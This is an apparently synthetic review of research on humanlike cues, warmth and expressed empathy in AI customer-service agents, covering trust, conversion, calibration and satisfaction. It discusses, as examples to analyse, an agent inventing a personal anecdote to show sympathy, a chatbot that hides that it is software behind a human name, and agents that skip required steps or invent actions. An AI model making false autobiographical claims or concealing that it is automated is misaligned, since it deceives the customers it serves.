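# Humanlike Manner and Emotional Tone in AI Customer-Service Agents: Evaluation, Deception and Trust

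## AI customer-service agents, humanlike cues and expressed empathy

An AI customer-service agent, or AI agent for short, is software that converses with customers by text or voice on a company's behalf. It may answer a question about opening hours, rebook a flight or take a complaint about a late parcel. When it cannot resolve a request, it passes the conversation to a human representative. Companies often give their AI agents human features, such as a first name, a natural voice or frequent apologies. A company can add or remove most of these features without changing what the agent can do for a customer.

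Companies are adopting AI customer-service agents quickly. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) surveyed 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries, and 66% of service organisations reported using AI that takes action on its own, up from 39% a year earlier. This figure probably overstates how many companies use such agents to serve customers, because Salesforce sells the software and the figure includes agents that only help staff. Customers' use of company-provided chatbots, however, showed no statistically significant change since 2022 in a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026).

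### How an AI agent handles a request

An interactive voice response (IVR) phone menu or a scripted chatbot follows a fixed decision tree. The customer presses 2, or picks "Where is my order?" from a list, and each choice leads to a prewritten step. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, credit this design with keeping the company's procedure intact. But the design is rigid, so it can't help a customer whose problem is not on the list.

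An AI agent replaces much of the tree with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel containing a child's birthday present was due on Tuesday but has not arrived. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, describe how the work is usually divided. An "orchestrator" interprets the message and picks a skill, here late deliveries. A second model works within that skill. It asks for the order number if the customer left it out, then finds the parcel by calling a tool, which is a function that reads or changes the company's records. It then applies the company's rules to the result. The conversation ends when the agent has dealt with the problem, hands over to a person or determines that the request is outside its scope.

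Companies give the model their policies largely as written instructions. The bank NatWest has built an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Its instructions contain a role, standards of behaviour, a sequence of questions and a set of "don'ts" (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, *Helping Customers in Distress*, 2026). *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes such policies as multi-page rulebooks of what to verify, offer and confirm before each booking, order change or payment request. Some systems add a check outside the model. In *CXBench* (2026), a test built on regulated customer workflows, the agent starts with the customer's opening message, the policy and a list of permitted tools. By default, the surrounding software submits a drafted form only after the customer has confirmed it.

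These checks exist because a flexible agent can skip a step that a phone menu could not. Balaji and colleagues give the example of an agent that verifies a loan applicant's identity but approves the loan without a risk assessment, which gives the customer what they wanted but breaks the bank's rules. How a company arranges the work makes a large difference. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.564 out of 1 for following the procedure when the researchers put it all into one long set of instructions, and 0.717 when a control program gave it one step at a time.

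Passing the conversation to a human representative is called escalation. NatWest's system escalates when a customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability, and a separate model monitors for both. Not every product called an AI agent has all these features. Gartner notes that many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, while customers increasingly expect them to act.

Voice agents are often text agents with speech added. The production systems that Balaji and colleagues describe, which handle more than 6,000 calls a day, turn speech into text, run the same workflow as a text agent and turn the answer back into speech. Making the voice warmer would not help such a system find a parcel faster.

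### The cue and what the customer makes of it

A humanlike cue is a design feature that encourages people to see something human in a machine. Anthropomorphism is a customer's attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to the machine. Researchers have often used one word for both. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue for distinguishing them because either can occur without the other. They write mainly about robots, but the distinction readily applies to customer-service agents.

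Take an agent that a retailer has named Maya and given a photograph. One customer decides that Maya is annoyed with him, and here the cue has produced the attribution it invites. Another types "ORDER STATUS" as if into a search box and thinks no more about it, so the cue is present and the anthropomorphism is not. A third customer uses a bare tracking page with no name or face, gets "not found" three times and concludes that the thing is being stubborn. That is anthropomorphism with no humanlike cue behind it. (The remaining case, a plain machine that people treat as a plain machine, needs no explaining.)

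Researchers therefore can't measure anthropomorphism by counting an agent's humanlike cues, or describe its design by asking customers how human it felt. Some standard instruments don't separate the two. Phillips and de Visser point out that the anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed questionnaires, a common set of rating scales for robots, mixes items about humanlike appearance with items about what people attribute to the machine. A high score could come from either kind of item.

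### Four families of cue

Identity cues, such as a name, a photograph or a job title, suggest who is speaking. A job title also implies a role and perhaps some training.

Language cues are humanlike features of an agent's wording. *Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists "I", phrases such as "I think" and "I understand", and emojis among its cues. Humour and small talk about the weekend are also language cues. The review cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which humanlike cues had a small positive effect, on average, on how people respond to text agents.

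Voice and timing are another group of humanlike cues. In speech, these include intonation, accent, pauses and fillers such as "um". In text, a typing indicator or a short delay can make an instantly generated answer look as though a person had written it.

The last group of cues is claims of feeling or experience, such as "I feel terrible about this" or "I've had one of those days too". *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts cues differently, into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones, and groups emotional expression with pronouns and politeness as linguistic. In customer service, emotional expression is worth separating from the other two, because "I feel terrible" makes a claim about the speaker's inner state that can be false, whereas the pronoun "I" hints at a speaker.

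### One late parcel, four replies

The word empathy covers several things that can occur separately when a machine is speaking. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) use a standard division between cognitive empathy, the ability to grasp another's emotional state and take their perspective, and affective empathy, which is sharing that state. Customer service needs a third term, expressed empathy, for wording that acknowledges a customer's feelings or claims to share them, whether or not the speaker has either kind of empathy. In this sense, both an AI agent and a bored human representative reading from a card express empathy.

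In the birthday present example, the agent has found the parcel at a depot, delivery is now due on Thursday, and company policy allows a refund of the delivery charge. The four replies below differ only in their openings. Each then gives these facts and offers the refund.

| Version | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Your parcel is delayed." |
| Courteous | "Thank you for letting us know, and we apologise for the delay." |
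| Sympathetic | "I'm so sorry. I understand how upsetting it is when a birthday present doesn't arrive." |
| Falsely autobiographical | "Oh no, that happened to me too! My nephew's present came a week late and I felt awful." |

The courteous reply adds little beyond manners. Its apology comes from "we", the company, which caused the delay and can properly apologise for it. The sympathetic reply uses "I" and names a feeling. The agent has picked up from the message that the customer is probably upset, which resembles cognitive empathy at least in its results. Many customers will take "I understand" as a set phrase rather than a report on the software's inner life, but others may take it literally. The falsely autobiographical reply is untrue on any reading, whether or not software could ever feel anything, because there is no nephew and there was no present. Whether and when such a reply wrongs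 the customer is a further question.

Expressed empathy also varies in how precisely it names the person's feeling. Septianto (2026), in *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service*, reports that people responded better to a service robot that said "I understand you are feeling angry" than to one that said "I understand you are feeling bad".

Customers may not draw these distinctions. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support, with separate sets of questions on empathy and anthropomorphism. They found that the answers to both sets combined into a single quality, which they named "Humanlikeness". Seeking emotional support is different from seeking customer service, so the result may not transfer. If it does, a customer who rates an AI agent as empathetic may partly be saying that it seemed human.

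### Why people respond socially to machines

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass gathered experiments in which people treated computers much as they treat each other. For instance, people were polite to computers and responded differently to a machine with a female voice than to one with a male voice. The idea became known as "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that people favoured a computer on their own team, and that these effects appeared even in people who denied that a computer deserved social treatment.

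The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers, based on the idea that people judge an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer is the one asking. A desktop computer taught students some facts, quizzed them and then praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer on that same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". Students who answered on the same machine still rated it higher, at 5.6 on the study's index, against 4.5 from those who used the other machine.

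That study had ten people in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference, with 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty. Computers that behaved at all socially were strange in the early 1990s and no longer are, so the effect may fade for chatbots as well. Heyselaar also acknowledges other possibilities, including that people today may assume all computers are connected and so have been polite on both machines.

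The failed replication seriously weakens the original claim that everyone responds this way automatically, regardless of experience. We can infer much less from it about current AI agents, because the experimenters had removed almost every humanlike cue from their desktop computer, while an AI agent can have a name, a voice and an answer fitted to what the customer just wrote. The research review in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people still judge polite systems more trustworthy, even though the courtesy has no social relationship behind it.

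Nass and his colleagues did not regard people's social responses to computers as anthropomorphism, which they took to involve a conscious belief that the machine has human characteristics. A customer can thank an AI agent out of habit without holding that belief.

To explain why people believe that nonhuman things have human qualities, psychologists mostly turn to the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out in *On seeing human* (2007). The first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is people's extensive knowledge of humans, which they apply to anything that brings it to mind. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and understand what something is doing. The third, sociality motivation, is the wish for company, which leads people to anthropomorphise more when they lack connection with others.

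All three could be at work in the parcel case. The name Maya brings to mind what the customer knows about people. The customer wants to know why the answer keeps changing, and "she's covering for the courier" is at least an explanation. A lonely customer may be readier than a busy one to treat the exchange as companionship. A company controls the name but has much less control over the other two, which is one reason the same design can affect two customers quite differently.

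### Expectations, trust and the outcomes that studies measure

Humanlike cues also shape what customers expect. If Maya talks like an experienced representative, the customer may assume she can do what one does, such as call the depot or make an exception to a rule. If she can't, the result is an expectation violation, a mismatch between what a customer expects of an agent and what it does. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that people feel discomfort, or reject a system, when its humanlike appearance exceeds its abilities. They advise designers to adjust an agent's humanlikeness to match its competence. This is sensible but hard to apply to an agent that handles refunds well and customs disputes poorly, because it uses the same voice for both.

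The same unevenness complicates trust. Amat-Lefort and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is. If Maya gets 95% of refund questions right and 60% of customs questions, a customer with calibrated trust accepts her answer about the refund and checks the one about customs. Ferrario and colleagues warn that humanlike cues can disrupt this calibration by making a system seem more caring or competent than it is.

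Studies of AI agents measure several outcomes, and results for one do not apply to the others. Researchers usually measure trust and satisfaction with questionnaires. Purchase may mean a recorded sale or only a stated intention to buy, as in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*. Satisfaction in particular combines customers' judgments of how a company treated them and what they got. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) scored treatment and remedies separately in simulated complaints. GPT-5 scored 18.9% higher on its remedies than on its treatment of the customer, although GPT-5 was also the main judge. Agents in these tests often offered compensation before finding out what was wrong.

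Resolution means that the customer's problem is solved, which is different from the customer being pleased or never reaching a person. One executive quoted by Salesforce celebrates "deflecting" nearly 68% of support calls, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those callers got what they needed.

An agent's good communication is weak evidence that it resolved the customer's problem. Laskar and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 simulated support cases, with procedures drawn from real transcripts, and used language models to grade the conversations against written criteria. GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, performed best and averaged 4.23 out of 5 for communication. Yet only 45% of its conversations passed overall, which required an appropriate outcome, close adherence to the procedure and no invented actions. The pass rate ranged from 34% to 59% depending on the judge,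 so the exact figure deserves little weight, but even the most lenient judge failed about two in five conversations.

Repeat contact, when a customer comes back about the same problem, is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. The parcel customer might give Maya five stars on Tuesday evening, which is all a satisfaction survey would record, and then write again on Friday because nothing has arrived.

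## How humanlike cues affect trust, sales and use

A customer might give an AI agent named Maya five stars because the refund was generous rather than because of the agent's name. To measure the name's effect, researchers have to assign it at random, so that customers who meet Maya do not differ on average from those who meet the same software without a name. Many experiments do this with paid volunteers and imagined purchases. Two field experiments did something similar with people who were using a service for their own purposes, and in both the more humanlike version led people to do more.

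### A chatbot that bought used clothes

For *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) worked with an American retailer that buys used women's clothing from customers and resells it. They built a chatbot for the retailer's Facebook page, using software that predates today's large language models. The chatbot asked customers what they had to sell and made a cash offer. Customers who accepted gave their name, address and phone number and received a shipping label, at which point the researchers counted them as converted.

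The experiment switched three humanlike cues on or off independently for each of 323 customers in November and December 2018. Customers given the humour cue saw one of four jokes just before the offer, while the others saw a request to wait and a five-second pause. With the delay cue, replies arrived at the pace of someone typing 70 words a minute. The social presence cue combined a human first name, casual wording, a typing indicator and read receipts.

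| Cues the customer met | Estimated conversion | Difference from no cues | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | | |
| One | 9.3% | +6.7 points | No |
| Two | 7.6% | +5.0 points | No |
| All three | 13.4% | +10.8 points | Yes |

The rise from 2.6% to 13.4% is fivefold, but it rests on very few people. Only 27 of the 323 customers in the experiment converted. About 40 customers would have met the chatbot with no cues and another 40 the one with all three, so the comparison is between roughly one conversion and five. A second experiment gives better reason to think the effect is real. In the summer of 2019, 546 customers met the chatbot with either the social presence bundle or no cues, and the bundle raised conversion by about five percentage points. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

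The effect of each cue is less certain. When Schanke and colleagues estimated the cues separately in the first experiment, humour raised conversion by 6.7 points, while delay and social presence had no detectable effect. A joke can put customers in a better mood without making the chatbot seem more human. Paid online workers who tried versions with a single cue also liked the joking chatbot more than the plain one, and the delayed chatbot less. However, these workers earned less per hour when the chatbot was slow, which gave them a reason to dislike the delay.

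The social presence bundle also changed what customers knew. The plain chatbot opened with "I am an automated service bot", while the humanlike one opened with "Hi I'm Teddy". The second greeting added a human name and dropped the plain statement that customers were dealing with software, and either change could have raised conversion. Schanke and colleagues tried to rule out concealment by having 52 paid workers use the most humanlike version, either with its human name or with the title "Customer Service Chatbot" instead. The workers who saw the title liked the chatbot somewhat more, and the researchers concluded that the extra sales did not depend on hiding the automation. But these workers weren't selling their own clothes, and they rated how pleasant the conversation was, which doesn't settle whether real customers would have converted as often had they seen the title.

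### Why customers cared more about the price

The researchers also varied the retailer's usual offer of $3.50 an item by a random amount, so that offers ranged from about $1.70 to $4.90. Each extra dollar per item raised conversion by about 15 percentage points when all three humanlike cues were present, but the size of the offer made no detectable difference when there were none.

By the study's estimates, the fully humanlike chatbot's advantage disappears once the offer falls about 50 cents below average. Customers seem to have been more willing to accept good offers from it, but no more willing to accept poor ones. This matters to a company that wants humanlike cues to make customers easier to please.

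*Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots*, the version published in 2021, suggests that a humanlike chatbot puts customers into a "fairness evaluation or negotiating mindset". People may treat a computer's price as fixed, like a vending machine's, but suspect that a person is trying to get the better of them. Some laboratory evidence from the ultimatum game is consistent with this. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Several experiments found that people refuse low offers more often from a person than from a computer, although at least one found the opposite.

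This explanation remains a conjecture because nobody asked the retailer's customers whether they thought the offers were fair. The separate estimates for each cue suggest a simpler one. Delay had the clearest influence on price sensitivity, and a slower conversation may give people longer to think about the money.

Schanke and colleagues also looked at where customers dropped out. Humanlike cues made no clear difference to whether customers gave the dimensions of their box. At the later step, where the chatbot asked for a legal name and phone number, customers whose chatbot used all three cues were 13.6 percentage points more likely to answer than those whose chatbot used none. The researchers took this to mean that people share personal information more readily with a humanlike chatbot. It could equally mean that those customers were keener to sell, since they had to answer to complete the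 sale.

### A warmer persona on a general AI platform

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, varied the overall manner of a large language model. In December 2025 they randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a platform based in Singapore, to one of two personas for 18 days. Each persona was a set of standing instructions about how the model should talk. The relational persona was warm, empathetic and engaging, and the neutral one was concise and kept to the task. Both used the same underlying model and had the same capabilities.

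Users of the warmer, relational persona exchanged 24.2% more chat rounds (one user message and the replies to it) and generated 12.3% more files, such as images, videos, slide decks and reports. That was about 2.3 extra rounds and 0.2 extra files per person over the 18 days. They therefore generated roughly 10% fewer files per round.

Agnes AI is a general AI platform where people chat, ask questions and make things, not a service for handling complaints, so results grouped by what people came for are more useful for customer service than the average. Li and colleagues sorted users by their opening message, which users wrote before seeing any reply in the assigned persona.

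| Opening message | Users | Chat rounds, first session | Files, first session | Number of later sessions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task to carry out | 3,960 | No significant effect | No significant effect | +12.2% |
| Social conversation | 3,248 | +16.0% | No significant effect | +49.4% |
| A question or topic to explore | 1,884 | +15.9% | +18.7% | No significant effect |

A customer with a missing parcel most resembles the first group. For those users, the warmer persona made no significant difference in the first session to how long they stayed, how much they wrote or what they produced. The study could have missed a small effect, but this was the largest of the three groups, and effects of about 16% appeared in the smaller ones. Over the following days, users of the relational persona did start more sessions with a task. That is useful for a platform people can use every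 day, but less desirable for a retailer handling a missing parcel.

The experiment can't show that warmth itself caused the extra conversation, because the two personas also differed in vocabulary, in how they handled conflict and in what Li and colleagues call interaction strategy. If the relational persona asked more follow-up questions, for instance, users would have had more to reply to.

### Competence, warmth and the two kinds of empathy

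People in the two field experiments were not asked how much they trusted the software. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did ask this, with 115 mostly young adults in Los Angeles. Participants chatted with Google's Gemini 2.0, an older model, about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other, they varied cognitive empathy (grasping what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. Participants rated the model on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

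| Quality, from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in perceived human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 points | No significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | +0.5 |

Broadly, warmth made the model seem human and competence made people trust it. Almost all the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. An AI agent that is already reasonably friendly may therefore gain little trust from being friendlier.

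The finding on cognitive empathy is uncertain. Moving that setting from minimal to maximal raised participants' ratings of the model's cognitive empathy by only 0.3 points, but raised their ratings of its competence by 0.8. The instructions may have made the answers more relevant to participants' questions, in which case participants were trusting better answers. The large lead for competence also depends on how bad the minimal version was, and a company would be unlikely to give customers a deliberately incompetent AI agent. The study also differed from real customer service in that no participant had a refund at stake.

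Hu, Acikgoz and Yu argue in *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots* that researchers have disagreed about anthropomorphism partly because they treated it as one thing. They identified three forms from consumers' own descriptions of humanlike chatbots. The physical form concerns looks, the emotional form concerns feelings, and the autonomous form is roughly the impression that the chatbot can think and act for itself.

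In Hu and colleagues' experiments, only autonomous anthropomorphism raised customers' satisfaction, by making the chatbot seem competent. Physical anthropomorphism had no significant effect. Emotional anthropomorphism made the chatbot seem warmer, but in practical settings the warmth did not make customers more satisfied. When emotional anthropomorphism was high, signs of autonomy did less to make the chatbot seem competent and so raised satisfaction less. A second experiment replicated this finding. In the parcel case, "I've found your parcel and rebooked it for Thursday" might impress a customer less if Maya first writes two sentences about her own distress.

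Both sets of results show that competence matters, but they differ on whether warmth interferes with it. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, warmth increased trust slightly and did not significantly weaken the effect of competence. Their participants had open-ended conversations and rated trust, while Hu and colleagues studied practical services and measured satisfaction, so the findings could both be right. The setting Hu and colleagues studied is closer to that of a company that handles refunds.

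### What earlier research measured

For several years, the standard reference on this question was *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, or study that combines the results of many others. It pooled 108 samples with 11,053 people who had dealt with physical robots, chatbots or other AI. Some individual studies had found that people were more willing to use a robot that seemed human, while others had found that they were less willing or that it made no difference. Durham University's summary for managers, *Should service robots look like us*, reports "strong positive effects on several marketing outcomes" from the pooled data.

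Those outcomes were mostly opinions and intentions, and the main one was whether people intended to use the robot. Blut and colleagues defined anthropomorphism as how humanlike a robot seemed to the customer, whatever its design. In their pooled correlations, people who saw a robot as humanlike tended to think well of it. This doesn't show that giving the robot a name would improve their opinion, since people who enjoy an exchange may afterwards describe the robot as more human. The link between seeming humanlike and intention to use was explained more clearly by how intelligent or useful the robot seemed than by rapport with it, which fits the later findings on competence.

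Experiments that assign the cue at random avoid the problem of which way the effect runs, though many still measure only intentions, not purchases. In *Business types matter*, for example, 520 paid online participants considered a chatbot for either a bank or a café, with a more or less humanlike name and profile picture. Participants had more favourable attitudes towards the more humanlike café chatbot and reported stronger intentions to use it and accept its recommendations.

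A newer meta-analysis, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), combined 943 results from studies published up to mid-2023. On average, people responded somewhat less favourably to chatbots than to human representatives. The gap was smaller in studies where the chatbot had a name and larger in studies where it looked more human. Because these studies also differed in other ways, both patterns are weaker evidence than experiments that randomly assign a name or picture. Still, they give companies reason to doubt that all humanlike cues work in the same direction. Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, likewise write that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated systems than to people.

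### Whether the added trust is calibrated

A humanlike cue that raises trust without improving the answers can leave customers' trust out of line with the quality of those answers. The cleanest way to test for this effect is to vary the cue while keeping the answers the same.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested two humanlike cues, a voice and the word "I", with 2,165 American adults. Each participant asked a simulated language model the same 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and got the same prewritten answers. All participants read the answers, and half also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. Separately, the researchers varied whether an answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants rated how accurate each answer was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were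 wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere.

People who heard the voice rated the same answers as more accurate. The effect was small, raising the odds of a higher rating by at most about a fifth, and the subject of the question affected ratings much more. The voice's effect was about half as large for questions about medication, where a mistaken belief could do more harm than on most of the other topics.

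The word "I" had no overall effect on perceived accuracy, but it raised the ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers. Participants also saw the medication answers as less risky to rely on when they began with "I", and the career answers as riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" sounded like an expert in the medication answers and like someone with an opinion in the career answers. They also point out that people may have stopped noticing a phrase that opened all 20 answers, whereas the voice was present throughout each answer.

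Neither cue changed how trustworthy participants found the system overall. The voice also did not change how risky they thought it would be to rely on the answers, or whether they said they would check them. This makes the result less alarming, because a customer who thinks an answer is slightly more accurate but still checks it is not much worse off. However, the study did not observe whether participants checked the answers, and people who say they would check may not do so.

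The same data show a problem with the older correlations. Participants who rated the system as more humanlike also rated it as much more trustworthy, but adding the voice made the system seem more human without changing its overall trustworthiness. Part of the correlation also came from the questionnaire itself, because one of the five items in the human-likeness score was a rating of how competent the system seemed.

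Kadambi and colleagues' results show a similar effect from wording. When the model was instructed to be warmer, participants rated its competence 0.4 points higher, even though its instructions about competence had not changed. The answers could also vary, so the study isolates the effect of manner less well than Cohn and colleagues' experiment. But Kadambi and colleagues' participants responded far more strongly to changes in competence than to changes in warmth, so a friendly manner did not stop them from noticing bad answers.

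These experiments show that a cue can change people's confidence even when the evidence stays the same. Whether this makes them worse calibrated depends on how confident they were to begin with. Suppose a customer guesses that Maya is right 80% of the time about both refunds and customs, when the true figures are 95% and 60%. If a pleasant voice raises both guesses to 85%, the customer's guess becomes more accurate for refunds and less accurate for customs. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to vary both the cue and the correctness of the answers, then see whether customers accept more right answers, more wrong ones or more of both. Cohn and colleagues did not vary correctness. They recommend using a voice only where the model is likely to be right, which is sensible, but a company would need to know which questions those are.

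### What engagement and intentions leave out

People can easily state an intention in a questionnaire, but findings from Gelbrich and colleagues give a reason to be careful about using intentions to predict behaviour. People's attitudes towards chatbots were clearly less favourable than towards human representatives, with a pooled correlation of −0.24. The correlation for behaviour towards the company, such as buying, was only −0.06 and not statistically significant. Gelbrich and colleagues take this as good news for automation, because customers complain but still buy. However, the behavioural figure for chatbots combines only seven results, too few to establish that there is no difference. Fewer than a third of all the studies involved a real interaction.

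Engagement is at least a measure of behaviour, but an increase can be a good or a bad sign. Four extra messages may come from a customer who is enjoying the conversation or from one who has had to explain the problem again. Different measures of engagement can also give different results. In the last six days of Li and colleagues' experiment, the relational persona raised the number of sessions by about 30% but the total time spent by less than 3%. A company could therefore report a large effect or a very small one, depending on which measure it chose.

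Conversion is closer to what a company cares about, but it leaves out much of what matters to customers. The clothing retailer's figures record who obtained a shipping label, but not who posted the clothes, whether the retailer paid the estimated price after inspecting them, or who later wished they had sold elsewhere.

Li and colleagues counted files, which look more like results than messages do, and the separate goals that the files served. They state that neither count establishes that users achieved what they set out to do. For example, someone who asks for a slide deck, rejects three versions and gives up on the fourth has generated four files without getting the deck they wanted.

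## How cheerful and sympathetic wording affects customers

Emotional wording, unlike a name or a typing delay, refers to feelings, either the speaker's ("I'm delighted to help!") or the customer's ("You must be so frustrated"). Companies generally advise human representatives to sound positive because customers tend to rate service more highly when the person providing it seems happy to help. Many companies assume the same advice holds for AI agents. Experiments support this assumption for some customers and situations, but for others, emotional wording leaves customers less satisfied than plain wording.

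### Cheerful wording

*Bots with Feelings* (2022), by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang, reports three laboratory experiments on cheerful wording. A neutral chatbot might write "I am handling your request today", while a cheerful one might write "I am delighted to handle your request today!" The cheerful chatbots also used more exclamation marks and words such as "happy" and "glad", according to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022).

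In the first experiment, 155 students sought help with an item missing from an order, and learned at the start of the conversation whether they were dealing with a human representative or a chatbot. Cheerful wording raised average satisfaction with the human representative from 5.86 to 6.57 on a seven-point scale (Mitchell, 2023, *Wall Street Journal*), but made no significant difference to satisfaction with the chatbot. With only about 39 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

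The researchers propose two opposing processes. One is emotional contagion, in which people catch a feeling from whoever displays it, often without noticing. In the Delve interview *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, Elizabeth Han says this happened with the chatbot too. The other process is expectation violation. People expect machines to have no feelings, so a "delighted" chatbot seems wrong to them and they rate the service lower. The third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, supported this account. On average, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

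The second experiment found that cheerful wording had a positive effect on some customers and a negative effect on others, a split that an average near zero can hide. Its 88 participants imagined returning a textbook and chatted with either a neutral or a cheerful chatbot. They then answered questions about the relationship they expected in customer service. People with a communal orientation expect a casual, personal interaction, while people with an exchange orientation expect a transaction and want to get it done.

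| Customer's orientation | Rating | Neutral chatbot | Cheerful chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | Satisfaction | 5.46 | 6.35 | +0.89 |
| Communal | Service quality | 5.22 | 6.11 | +0.89 |
| Exchange | Satisfaction | 6.71 | 6.28 | −0.43 |
| Exchange | Service quality | 6.43 | 5.86 | −0.57 |

An agent's cheerfulness can lift customers' moods through emotional contagion, whether they expect a personal exchange or a transaction. Customers who expect a personal exchange see little wrong with an agent saying "I'm delighted", so their better mood raises their rating. Those who expect a transaction find the cheerfulness odd because it violates their expectations, and this outweighs the effect of the better mood on their rating.

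If these averages held for a company's customers, and each customer clearly belonged to one group or the other, cheerful wording would raise average satisfaction when more than about a third of them were communal. But it would make the remaining customers less satisfied, and they were the group happiest with the neutral chatbot.

These figures are imprecise because the experiment was small. Participants also reported their orientation after the chat, so the chatbot's manner may have influenced their answers. Someone who has just enjoyed a cheerful conversation may be more likely to describe customer service as a personal relationship.

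Zhang suggested to Mitchell that companies could build chatbots that turn emotional wording on or off to suit the situation. Han told Delve that a company might work out what kind of customer it is serving from past conversations or the current one. The three experiments did not test whether software can identify customer types accurately, and a wrong guess about an exchange-oriented customer would cause the harm the switch is meant to avoid.

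### Sympathy after something has gone wrong

Customers with a complaint usually want sympathy more than cheerfulness, but sympathy from a chatbot can make their reaction worse. In *Bots with Empathy* (*MIS Quarterly*), Han, Yin and Zhang report three experiments in which a chatbot acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative feelings. At least one used a live chatbot built on a large language model. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions*, the messages often caused reactance, the negative response people have when they feel that their control or boundaries are under threat. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions. Their discomfort made the chatbot seem less competent and lowered their satisfaction and their ratings of service quality.

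Reactance differs from the expectation violation that cheerful wording can cause when a customer finds a machine's claim to be "delighted" absurd. Reactance can arise when a chatbot says "I can tell you're frustrated," because the customer learns that software has been assessing their mood and may find this intrusive. Han suggested that a chatbot work out from the conversation what kind of customer it is serving, which might provoke a similar objection if the customer noticed.

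Empathy from a person still helped, according to the University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026). Neither of the university's accounts gives the number of participants, the size of the effects or the chatbot's exact words. They establish the direction of the result, but a company could not use them to estimate how far satisfaction would fall.

The same researchers had earlier found signs that the effect depends on what the customer is upset about. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) proposed that sympathy about a bad experience with a product or service makes a chatbot seem warmer and improves customers' ratings, while sympathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent and lowers them. The paper described its laboratory evidence for these claims as only "suggestive". On this account, Maya could safely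 say in the parcel case that she is sorry about the courier's delay, but it would be worse to say how annoying it must be that she has misread the order number twice, because this draws attention to her mistake. The university's accounts of the later experiments don't mention an exception for bad experiences that weren't the chatbot's fault.

In 2026, business researchers in China found a similar harm in two online experiments and tested a remedy. Participants saw screenshots in which a shop had failed to send an order the customer needed for an important occasion. The plain reply said that the shop had sped up the order and would send a text message. The empathetic reply gave the same information but first acknowledged the customer's anxiety and disappointment, and it included heart and rose emojis. Among 213 participants, the empathetic reply lowered brand intimacy, a measure of how close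 people feel to a company, from 4.32 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated it as less authentic.

In the second experiment, with 355 participants, the researchers added a panel to some of the screenshots. It appeared to show the AI's internal state as it wrote the reply, with bars for emotions such as care, compassion and warmth. Without the panel, the empathetic reply scored 2.13 for brand intimacy and the plain one 3.92. With the panel, the scores were 4.56 and 4.95. The panel removed most of the harm done by the empathetic wording, but the plain wording still did slightly better.

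The sizes of these effects may not be reliable. The empathetic reply without a panel scored 3.87 in the first experiment and 2.13 in the second, although both experiments used the same screenshots and drew participants from the same online participant pool. Participants may also have been responding to how impressive the display looked rather than to what it contained.

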